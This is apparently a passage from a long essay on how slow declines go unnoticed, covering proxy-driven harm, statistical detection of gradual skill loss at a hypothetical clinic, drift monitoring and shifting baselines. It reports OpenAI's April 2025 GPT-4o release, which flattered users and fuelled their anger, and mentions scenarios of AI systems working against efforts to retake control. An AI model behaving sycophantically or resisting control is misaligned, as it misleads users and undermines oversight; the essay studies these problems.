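- Anyone who gives up the AI alone falls behind competitors.
- Those who profit from it lobby against restrictions.
- It is unclear whether things are going badly.
- Society comes to depend on the AI and forgets how to do without it.
- The systems themselves end up working against attempts to take back control.

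The third reason is the most directly relevant to monitoring. Clarke argues that people who think all is well can point to measurements, since the AI is improving exactly the things people measure, while those who disagree may have only a vague sense that the world could be better.

Clarke's human examples are mixed. One is CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke credits it with making cities much safer at first. Later, on his account, reported crime in New York fell by 80% in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. He thinks the pressure may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. His source is a podcast, and part of the problem was misreporting. Misreporting makes the figures wrong, whereas displacement can happen even when they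 are accurate. His other example is the pressure on academics to publish. It does some harm, but he considers it plausibly worthwhile on balance, and no better system is obviously available. Clarke calls his evidence from history far from decisive and leaves open how bad a world run on proxies would be.

The replies to Clarke were mostly friendly. Rohin Shah questioned one of his cases, biased policing algorithms. He argued that people might on reflection prefer such an algorithm, even one built on a bad proxy, to human officers who are also biased, if it lowered crime and costs. Shah also thought that AI systems would be easier to inspect than the people they replaced. A commenter named Ofer disagreed, noting that it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page than to find out why an algorithm showed someone a post.

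Some critics doubted there would be a slow phase. Vanessa Kosoy thought competition would push companies and governments towards AI systems that plan for the long term, and that such systems would end up acting maliciously. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, called the intermediate stages unstable because people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to undo the damage or lose control almost completely. Christiano conceded that the first half of his essay was misleading about timing, because the gradual period might seem quite brief to an onlooker. If they are right, displacement across a whole society may be too brief to be the main worry. The objection is much weaker for a clinic, where doctors can lose a skill within two years and no one expects the AI to seize power.

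### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI relied on improved measurements over a warning from its own staff when it released the GPT-4o model that flattered users. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

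Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the model because of a few people's impressions, despite the favourable test results, and it chose to launch.

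The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

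Wang and Huang use sycophancy as an example of their model at work. If the people who rate answers can't easily tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward for pleasing users will be too high compared with the reward for accuracy, and the AI will put too much effort into pleasing them. The two goods compete within a single reply, since the model can't both tell someone that his business plan is brilliant and explain why it will fail. Claude's users, too, gave higher ratings to conversations that showed signs of disempowerment, according to *Who's in Charge?*

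GPT-4o, however, is only a partial example of a metric that leaves something out. According to OpenAI, training already included a signal that restrained sycophancy, and the new signal diluted it. Wang and Huang's model also covers this case, since a quality that the evaluation measures can still receive less effort if the reward for it is too small. Sycophancy went entirely unmeasured only in the release process. This explanation comes from OpenAI, which describes it as early and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

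OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce even subtle updates. The account containing these promises is not evidence that OpenAI kept them. Outsiders can look for sycophancy results in later system cards and for announcements of small updates. The most important promise, to give testers' impressions more weight, is much harder to check because the public may never hear about a launch that was stopped by testers' unease.

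The case is limited as evidence about slow erosion because the model changed over two days, and people who had used it the week before could tell the difference. OpenAI also still had the old version and could restore it. If the model had become equally sycophantic through twenty small updates over two years, each version would have felt almost the same as the one before, and some users would never have used the original.

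## How long a slow decline stays hidden in noisy data

Suppose the clinic's managers start to measure the doctors' unaided rate. Every month the doctors do 100 procedures with the AI switched off, and the managers compare the share that finds a lesion with the original 28%, a fixed baseline that isn't updated as new results come in. The managers now have the right indicator and a sound baseline, but they still have to tell a real decline from chance.

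Monthly results would vary even if the doctors' skill never changed, because some months bring more patients with lesions than others. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a month's result and the true rate. For a share p found in n procedures it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.28 × 0.72 / 100) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. About two months in three would fall between 23.5% and 32.5% with no change in skill at all. The real decline, 0.25 points a month, is one eighteenth of the standard error. After a full year the true rate is down to 25%, yet the clinic still has a better than one in four chance of recording 28% or more that month.

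Comparing each month with the previous one is even less useful. Both results contain noise, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.3 points, while the doctors lose only 0.25 points in a month. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) shows this with simulated readings from an aircraft engine that was wearing out. One sensor's readings clearly rose over time, but the rise almost disappeared in a plot of the change from each reading to the next. A test has to combine evidence from many months to find a slow decline.

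### Control charts

A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind of control chart, tests each month's result separately and signals an alarm when one falls outside a limit, usually three standard errors from the baseline. For the clinic, the lower limit is 28 − 3 × 4.5, or about 14.5%. If skill were steady, chance would produce a result that low less than once in 1,000 months. But the true rate takes 54 months to fall to the limit, and by then the doctors have lost almost half their skill. An unlucky month may trigger the alarm sooner, so the clinic has about an even chance of an alarm by month 32, when the true rate is 20%.

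A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the shortfalls. Each month the clinic subtracts the new result and a small allowance for noise from the baseline, then adds the difference to the total. If the total falls below zero, the clinic resets it to zero so that earlier good months don't hide a recent decline. With the common settings, the allowance is half a standard error (2.2 points here) and the alarm sounds when the total passes five standard errors (22.4 points).

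For the first nine months, the clinic's average shortfall does not exceed the allowance, so the total does not tend to grow. In month 20, the average shortfall is 5 points, which adds 2.8 to the total. Without noise, the alarm would sound in month 22, after the true rate had fallen 5.5 points. Noise can make it sound earlier or later.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average wait for an alarm after a sudden shift of a given size. The table below lists those waits beside the month in which the clinic's decline reaches the same size. The waits would apply if the rate stopped falling at that point and each chart were restarted.

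| Month | True unaided rate | Fall in standard errors | Average wait, Shewhart chart | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25.8% | 0.5 | 155 months | 38 months |
| 18 | 23.5% | 1 | 44 months | 10 months |
| 36 | 19.0% | 2 | 6.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 54 | 14.5% | 3 | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

The CUSUM detects small shifts faster than the Shewhart chart without giving more false alarms. When both charts are set to detect rises as well as falls, the CUSUM gives one false alarm every 465 months on average, and the Shewhart chart gives one every 370. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large shifts, so people often run the two together.

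### Fitting a trend

The clinic could also draw the best straight line through its monthly results and ask whether the line slopes downwards by more than chance would explain. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for how long this takes. They study environmental records such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation, where the changes are slow and the readings noisy. The formula is

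n* = [ (3.3 × σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3)

- n* is the number of years of monthly data needed for a 90% chance of detecting the trend. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test.
- σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise.
- ω is the true trend per year, in the same units as σ. The bars mean that only its size counts, whether it goes up or down.
- φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between the noise in one month and the noise in the next. It is zero if each month's luck is independent.
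- 3.3 comes from the standard of proof. The test counts a slope as real when it is at least twice its own standard error, and a true slope of about 3.3 standard errors passes that test 90% of the time.

For the clinic, σ is 4.5 points, ω is −3 points a year and φ is zero. The result is 2.9 years, or about 35 months, by which time the doctors have lost 8.7 points. If the clinic accepted an even chance of detection, it would need about 25 months. These figures assume a single test on a date chosen in advance. A manager who refitted the line every month and acted the first time it looked convincing would get many more false alarms.

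Chance variation often carries over from one month to the next. For instance, a weak locum may stay on the rota for half a year and pull down several results in a row. Such runs look like trends, so the test needs more data to distinguish them from a real decline. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and the same σ, detection takes about 50 months, by which time the loss has grown to 12.5 points.

The clinic's managers would not know the autocorrelation of their data in advance, and they would need a long record to estimate it. If they estimated it at 0.5 from their first 24 months, the method in Weatherhead and colleagues' paper would put the detection time anywhere between about 31 and 80 months. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a trend of 5% a decade in ultraviolet radiation would take between 15 and 24 years to detect at 14 American stations that measured it.

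### Slower declines and smaller losses

According to the formula, if the doctors' skill falls at half the speed, the clinic takes longer to detect the decline but has lost less skill when it does. The arithmetic so far may seem to suggest that people lose more of a good before they notice when it erodes more slowly, but they lose less.

| Fall per month | Months to detect with 90% power | Points lost by then |
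|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 8.7 |
| 0.125 | 55 | 6.9 |
| 0.0625 | 88 | 5.5 |

This happens because a slower decline gives the clinic more data, which averages out the noise and lets the test detect a smaller total change. In general, detection time grows as the decline slows, but less than in proportion. A decline that is eight times slower takes four times as long to detect, and half as much has been lost by then.

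Cao and colleagues designed an alarm for machinery in which some sensors start to drift at an unknown moment, and proved an upper limit on its average delay. The limit varies with the speed of drift in the same way as the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, and it accurately approximated the average delay in 500 simulations. The alarm requires each sensor's normal average from before the drift, which corresponds to the clinic's 28%.

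Slowness alone therefore does not prevent monitoring from detecting a decline. If the clinic measures the unaided rate and keeps comparing it with a fixed baseline, it will eventually detect a steady decline of any speed, and it will detect the slowest ones while most of the skill remains.

A small loss that lasts a long time can still do more total harm than a larger one found quickly. In the 100 unaided procedures a month, the doctors would miss about 150 more lesions than at their old rate before the clinic detected the original decline, and about 190 more if the decline were half as fast. To detect the slower decline, the clinic would also have to keep measuring in the same way for over four and a half years, and a manager who sees no clear trend after three may well spend the money elsewhere.

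### Why real records are harder to read

The 4.5 points of noise in the example are a minimum, because they include only the chance variation in a sample of 100 procedures. Doctors also differ in skill, and the rota changes from month to month. If this raised the noise to 6 points, detecting the decline with a fitted trend would take 42 months instead of 35.

Changes in the mix of patients a clinic sees can also look like a loss of skill or hide one. In the 3,079 patients covered by *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and polyp detection rate at endoscopy*, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 6.4% of those under 50 and 25.8% of those over 50. At those rates, if the share of patients over 50 fell by ten percentage points, the overall detection rate would drop by 1.9 points even if the doctors' skill stayed the same. That drop equals nearly eight months of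 the clinic's decline. An equal rise in the share of older patients would hide a decline of the same size.

A clinic can adjust its figures only for patient characteristics it records, such as age. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, used CUSUM charts to monitor the output of AI tools that read chest X-rays. It adjusted for age and sex, but acknowledges that this may not account for every difference between patients.

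A sudden change in how people produce the numbers can delay detection further. In an example from Weatherhead and colleagues, a station replaces an instrument and all later readings shift by an unknown amount, so analysts have to estimate the shift as well as the trend. If the replacement comes halfway through the record, detection takes up to 1.59 times as long, which could extend the clinic's 35 months to about 55.

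Ignoring the shift is worse. Suppose the clinic buys a sharper camera halfway through its 35 months, and this raises the unaided rate by 3 points. A line fitted without allowing for the camera would make the doctors' skill appear to fall at less than half its true speed.

A new version of an AI model can cause the same kind of jump in any record that includes the AI's work, such as the clinic's ordinary detection rate, and a developer may release several versions in three years. A new version doesn't directly affect the unaided rate, which is measured with the AI off, but it could change how much the doctors rely on the AI and so how fast they lose their skill.

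Weatherhead and colleagues recommend running a new instrument alongside the old one for a while and measuring the difference between them. In one of their ten-year examples, a shift halfway through made the estimated trend 1.8 times as uncertain, and good overlapping measurements reduced this to 1.2 times. A hospital could similarly run the old and new versions of a model on the same scans before retiring the old one.

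Overlap does not help a clinic that has no measurements from before it adopted the AI. Fitting the trend in the formula means estimating both the starting rate and the slope. If the clinic knew for certain that the doctors started at 28%, and required the line to begin there, it would need only about 22 months for 90% power instead of 35. Knowing the starting rate is also much of the reason the CUSUM does so well in the example. If the clinic starts measuring two years after adoption, its first results will be around 22%, and its records will not show that the doctors were once six points better.

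Old data may be gone by the time someone needs them. The monitoring platform in the FAMOS study kept raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period, so they could not redo the analysis for that site.

A record of human performance can also end when AI takes over the work, just as the record becomes most useful. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if AI reported some X-rays with no radiologist involved, hospitals could no longer use discrepancy audits, a traditional check on the quality of reports. It suggests giving radiologists a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reports as normal. This would check the AI and keep some human readings on record.

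### Research on drift in machine-learning systems

Engineers who run AI systems face a related problem called drift, a lasting change in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that detectors generally compare a reference set of data with a current one and react when the difference passes a threshold. It adds that a monitoring system built on one method will have blind spots its operators don't know about.

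Sudden drift is usually easy to find. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a parking service whose use of computing power became far more erratic after a software update. The monitoring system required three detectors to agree before raising an alarm, and it raised one about ten minutes after the update.

Gradual drift is hardest to detect at the start. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that learn by trial and error, includes a simulated machine that wears out over 200 steps. At first its behaviour is almost indistinguishable from normal, so detectors for individual odd readings miss the change. As the wear continues, the deviations build into a cumulative signal that suits a CUSUM. An earlier paper, *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), found that conventional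 methods tend to report a gradual transition late, and as a single change at about its midpoint. A clinic relying on such a report might look for the cause in the wrong year.

Several results suggest that slow declines can take only modestly longer to detect when the detector has good data. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested a system that monitors an image classifier and decides how to respond to drift. The system detected a sudden change after 15 time steps on average, a fast gradual one after 16 and a slow one after 19. Recovery times differed more, at 58 steps after the sudden change and 72 after the slow one. The paper concludes that gradual drift is "not primarily a detection problem" and attributes the difficulty to pacing the checks that follow detection. However, the drift was artificial, and even the slow version developed within a short test.

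Combining detectors also helps. In simulations of AI agents, *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) paired a moving average, which responds well to gradual drift, with a test for sudden shocks across several measures at once. The pair caught 90% of cases of gradual drift, 22% faster than the moving average alone, but raised false alarms 10% of the time. A clinic that ran such a test monthly would average more than one false alarm a year.

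Monitors do much worse when the right answers are missing or late. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, notes that detectors based on a model's errors often react late to gradual drift, because the errors may increase only after the data have changed. In a mental health example from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as the researchers gradually altered the simulated data. None of the monitors that worked without the right answers gave a reliable warning.

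A detector that did receive the right answers could measure the fall in precision directly. Its alarms came a week late when the answers were delayed by a week, and it raised no alarm during the test when they were delayed by a month. The month-long result is weak evidence, since the simulation covered only about 33 days and left the detector almost no time to react. But the paper describes a one-year delay as the most realistic for mental-health outcomes, and that delay would add to the time needed to distinguish the decline from noise.

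Some teams already check for gradual drift separately from sudden drops. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that scores their results every four hours. One check compares the latest scores with those from the past week to catch sudden drops. Another compares the past week's average with the past 30 days' average to catch slow erosion, although both averages move forward with the data. The monitor also raises an alert when scores suddenly improve, since in a stable system this is more likely a fault in the data than a real gain.

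All of this work concerns the performance of AI systems, and applying it to the people who use them takes more than a new data source. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for how people and automated controllers work together, notes that standard drift detection assumes a single model and a continuous supply of correct answers for calculating its error rate. At the clinic, such a detector would monitor the AI but not the doctors.

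## How the standard of comparison shifts as things get worse

So far, the clinic's managers have compared the doctors' unaided rate with a fixed baseline, the 28% from before the AI arrived. Suppose they instead use a rolling baseline, the mean of the previous twelve monthly results. If the true rate falls steadily by 0.25 points a month, last month's rate was 0.25 points above the current one, the rate two months ago was 0.5 points above it, and so on up to 3 points for the same month last year. These twelve differences average 0.25 × 6.5, or about 1.6 points. The managers can expect to see that same gap after one, two or four years of decline, however much skill the doctors have lost in total.

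The table shows the gap managers could expect from several comparisons if the decline continued for four years. Actual results would vary randomly around these values.

| The latest result compared with | After 12 months (true rate 25%) | After 24 months (22%) | After 48 months (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 28% | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | 12.0 points |
| The same month a year earlier | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
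| The mean of the previous 12 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The previous quarter, using quarterly means | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The previous month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same reasoning gives a limit for a window of any length. If the rate never falls by more than d points in a month, the rate k months ago was at most k × d points higher than it is now. The mean of the last w months is therefore higher than the present rate by at most

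d × (1 + 2 + … + w) / w = d × (w + 1) / 2

If the baseline is the average of the previous w months, the gap between it and the current value grows for the first w months of a steady decline and then stays constant. That constant gap equals the monthly decline multiplied by the average age of the data in the baseline, which is 6.5 months for a twelve-month window.

A trigger set at a gap of T points will then go off only by chance if the decline is slower than 2T / (w + 1) points a month. With a trigger at 3 points and a twelve-month window, that limit is about 0.46 points a month. At almost that rate, the doctors' unaided rate could fall from 28% to zero in about five years, and the expected gap would stay below 3 points throughout.

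A longer window helps somewhat. With 24 months of data in the baseline, the clinic's original decline of 0.25 points a month produces a 3-point gap in month 20, when the doctors have lost 5 points. A comparison with the original 28% would show a 3-point gap in month 12.

The managers would also misread what happens after the decline ends. If the unaided rate levelled off at 22% after two years, the gap would shrink to zero over the third year as the twelve-month baseline filled with months at 22%. If some retraining then raised the rate to 23%, the managers would see it as one point better than normal, even though it was still five points worse than before the AI.

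Rolling baselines are useful because they expose sudden faults and adapt to harmless changes, such as a younger mix of patients. But they adapt to a loss of skill in the same way.

### Moving baselines in the supervision of AI

A dashboard that compares this quarter with last quarter uses a rolling baseline that is only one quarter old. Even a monitor designed to catch slow declines may use a recent baseline. To check for slow erosion, MOSS compares the past week with the past 30 days. The midpoints of these periods are only about twelve days apart, so a steady decline never shows up as more than about twelve days' worth of loss.

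A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one creates another kind of moving baseline. Suppose the clinic's supplier releases a version every quarter and approves it if the detection rate would drop by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version's. After twelve versions, the recorded detection rate could have fallen from 34% to 28%, the rate the doctors achieved before they had any AI, even though every version passed. Random error can have the same effect even if the supplier allows no decline, because a test on limited data will sometimes pass a worse version, and the next version then has to match only that one.

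Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the approval of successive updates to medical AI. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that did not guarantee control of their error rates. Policies that did guarantee it limited bio-creep without blocking many useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees of earlier methods of this sort hold only if the data distribution stays the same, so a hospital whose patients or equipment change over the years cannot rely on them. Both papers concern the quality of AI software, not the skill of the people using it.

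A test of human skill can drift in a similar way if its makers keep resetting the scale to fit the people who currently take it. Suppose a professional body sets its members' average score to 100 each year. If all members became equally worse at working without AI, their scores would stay the same. A hospital that ranked its doctors against one another would also miss a shared decline, because the doctors' ranks would not change.

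New staff bring their own baseline. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of a skill someone once had as the most visible of the failures it considers, because earlier assessments showed the person was competent. A doctor who trained with AI from the beginning has no such assessment. If she finds lesions in 22% of patients on her first unaided test and again ten years later, her file will show no loss. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) predicts that where AI has taken over the work that used to train junior staff, the gap in their judgement will remain invisible until the organisation meets a new problem that nobody there has learned to solve.

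Comparing AI users with people who work without AI might seem to solve all this, since it needs no memory of the past. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, presents a mathematical model in which that comparison can fail too. Each person has a skill between 0 and 1, which grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. People also copy one another, and so move back and forth between working with AI and without it. As more people use AI, those working without it at any moment are increasingly people who have only just given it up and have not regained their skill. In the simplest version, where success has almost no influence on whom people copy, the average skill of non-users settles at

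1 − x / (1 + ρ)

where x is the share of people using AI, and ρ is large when skills change quickly compared with how often people switch. Lambiotte's usual value for ρ is 0.4. The table shows what the model's equations imply at that value for two levels of adoption.

| Share using AI | Average skill, non-users | Average skill, users | Difference | Average skill, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
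| 80% | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The population has lost three quarters of its skill, but the difference between the groups is the same as before. A researcher who measured only that difference would conclude that nothing had changed. The model is not based on data, and the result depends on people switching back and forth. Someone who never used AI would keep a skill close to 1, so a holdout group (people kept off the system for comparison) would remain a sound standard if its members really avoided AI.

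### Forgetting how things used to be

The people who read the dashboards also have mental baselines. Most of the evidence about these baselines comes from research on fish, birds, weather, pictures of coins and coloured dots, so it applies to people who work with AI only by analogy.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses against them. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the new scientists treat those smaller stocks as normal. Over several generations, the profession can come to accept a huge loss and set recovery targets far too low.

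Papworth and co-authors (2009) distinguished two kinds of forgetting behind shifting baseline syndrome. In generational amnesia, younger people never knew the earlier conditions, and nobody has told them. In personal amnesia, people lived through the change but now believe things were always this way. At the clinic, a doctor hired last year might have generational amnesia. A doctor who has worked there for twenty years would have personal amnesia if she believed she had always missed this many lesions when working without help.

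*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020) used large online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten UK bird species, and found some evidence of both generational and personal amnesia. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), participants' baseline seemed to shift with each generation, while only a few participants showed personal amnesia. Those few had a good idea of how common the birds now were relative to one another, but remembered no change.

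Many older participants had noticed the gradual change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, two of the three most threatened species in the survey, older people were more likely to judge the decline accurately and to support conservation. If the same holds at work, staff who remember how things were before the AI are a useful source of warnings, but only until they leave.

The syndrome may matter less among people who deal with the subject professionally. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who managed, monitored or set targets for birds in England. Their level of experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were now, how many there had been at their peak, or how many there should be. A sample of 44 could easily miss a small effect, but by the study's calculations, effects of the size observed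 would make little practical difference even if a larger sample confirmed them. This may be because people who monitor birds know the historical counts and don't have to rely on memory. The clinic's managers could likewise consult a historical figure if somebody had recorded the unaided rate before the AI arrived and kept the record.

### How unusual weather becomes ordinary

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses tweets about weather to measure how fast people's idea of normal changes. The study collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, it counted the tweets about weather and calculated how far the temperature differed from that county's average for the same week from 1981 to 1990. Some places and seasons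 had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so the study could test whether people who had lived with a change for years still commented on it.

In cold weather, a week about 3°C colder than the old average at first brought more tweets about the weather than usual. But in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer did. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though Moore and colleagues could estimate that effect less precisely. The overall pattern suggested that people compare today's weather with that of two to eight years ago, and especially two to four years ago.

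People stopped commenting on the weather while it was still making them unhappy. To test whether they had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of all tweets that did not mention weather. These remained more negative during unusually cold weeks, and during unusually hot and humid ones, even after five to ten years of exposure. This is the most worrying finding for slow erosion because it suggests that people's silence about a loss is poor evidence that it has stopped mattering to them.

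Moore and colleagues then applied this moving standard to 40 climate simulations of the 21st century under high emissions. Temperatures rose far above a fixed 1981 to 2010 baseline, but the average year was only slightly warmer than the moving standard, and 26% of years were cooler than it.

The number of tweets is an imperfect measure of what people notice, because someone may know that winters have changed and be tired of saying so. A moving standard based on what people saw two to eight years earlier hides changes that take decades much better than changes that take two years. If the clinic's managers judged skill this way, then at month 24 they would still be using the years before the AI as their standard, and would notice the whole six-point loss. But people experience the third week of January only once a year, and they may update their standard faster for something they see every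 day.

How the data are presented also affects whether people notice a gradual change. *Informing the Boiling Frog* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments with 799 people, in which some saw a town's temperatures over the years and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The two sets of data were generated with matching correlations, so neither had the stronger trend. Participants who saw the lake data nonetheless thought climate change had affected the town more, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a modest but clear difference. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen the temperatures. The pattern held with real lake and temperature records.

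Liu and co-authors explain that people tend to treat a gradual rise in temperature as ordinary variation, but see a run of winters without ice as a sudden change. In a follow-up experiment with 398 people, the lake data did create this illusion. The clinic might similarly get more attention by reporting how many doctors passed an unaided test each quarter than by reporting their average rate, but the number of passes would leave out how well each doctor did. The participants also saw the whole record, including the early years. The experiments therefore show that people can notice a gradual change in a good chart, but not that they would notice it while living through it without one.

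### Judging conduct that gets worse in small steps

Writers on gradual decline often cite an experiment that they should no longer rely on. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four laboratory studies in which people had to catch others cheating. In one of them, 76 participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with someone's estimate of the money inside. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so they gained from approving inflated ones. Before approving an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate within 10%. They had a one-in-ten chance of being checked at random, and lost $5 if the check found that they had approved an estimate outside that range.

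The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. They first exceeded the 10% limit in round 4, by about 20 cents. Both groups saw the same estimates from round 11 onwards. Gino and Bazerman concluded from the four studies that people were less likely to object when misconduct grew gradually, partly because they failed to notice it.

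Bazerman no longer stands by the 2009 paper's claims. He wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors give information about their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes evidence of fraud in other research by Gino, who denies wrongdoing. The failed replication alone is enough reason to set the 2009 result aside.

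Other experiments test whether people slide gradually into misconduct of their own, and their results conflict. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found in four experiments that participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they had the opportunity straight away than after engaging in minor corruption. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) found in six experiments that repeated dishonest acts can turn into continuous cheating, and that gradual change makes this more likely. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *The slippery slope* that people find ways to excuse themselves as their offences slowly grow. Even if these studies agreed, they would be little evidence about a manager who overlooks a decline in her staff's skill. People deciding whether to cheat know what they are doing and can weigh the guilt against the money, but she may never have noticed the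 decline.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people change their standards when the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. Participants sorted dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge innocent ones unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* describes the effect as robust across contexts but in need of new data. On that page, a researcher is seeking collaborators for a new replication.

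This finding does not transfer neatly to erosion, because in these experiments people's standards became stricter as a problem became rarer. By analogy, a reviewer whose AI made fewer serious errors might start objecting to trivial ones. To hide erosion, the effect would have to work in the other direction, so that people stopped seeing poor explanations as poor once they became common. That is plausible if people judge each case against others they have seen recently. Warnings and payment failed to prevent the shift in the experiments, which suggests that telling staff to keep their old standards in mind may not be enough in either direction.

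### What people who use AI report about themselves

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) provides some evidence from a three-wave survey of AI users. The share who felt confident about solving difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% in the first wave to 72.7% in the third, and the share who felt confident about checking answers to them fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. For simple problems, confidence in working alone rose slightly, from 95.2% to 100%, but confidence in checking fell from 100% to 86.4%. Over the same period, the share who treated AI as normal for "regular works" rose from 19.0% to 65.2%.

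The study interprets the falls in confidence as a loss of skill, but some participants may have become more realistic about abilities that had not changed. The percentages also suggest that only about twenty people answered each question. If so, a few people changing their minds could account for much of the movement.

The answers also don't show that participants noticed a decline. Participants only said how confident they felt at the time, and the researchers compared this with a fixed baseline, their answers in the first wave. A participant could have reported low confidence in the third wave and sincerely believed that he had always felt that way. To test for personal amnesia, the researchers would have to ask participants in the last wave how confident they had been in the first, and compare their recollections with their original answers.

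## Why gradual loss produces no event that calls for a decision

Suppose the clinic measures its doctors' unaided rate and keeps comparing it with the original 28%. The managers can now see the decline, but they still need a prompt to decide what to do about it. In many organisations that prompt is a written rule, and the written rules on AI mostly apply to events such as a death, a system failure or a model passing a test of dangerous ability. The doctors' rate falls six percentage points in 24 months without any such event.

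### Four definitions of an incident

The table shows how three AI laws and the definitions of the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) apply to the clinic's loss. The two American laws cover only frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, so the last column assumes that the clinic's tool runs on one.

| Text and term | What sets it off | Deadline for a report | Does the clinic's loss qualify? |
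|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that leads to one of four listed harms | 15 days, or less for deaths and some large disruptions | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death, injury or catastrophe involving a frontier model, or a model that deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Similar to California | 72 hours | No |
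| OECD, "AI incident" | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm | None | Only once someone comes to harm |
| OECD, "AI hazard" | The same, if it could plausibly lead to harm | None | Probably |

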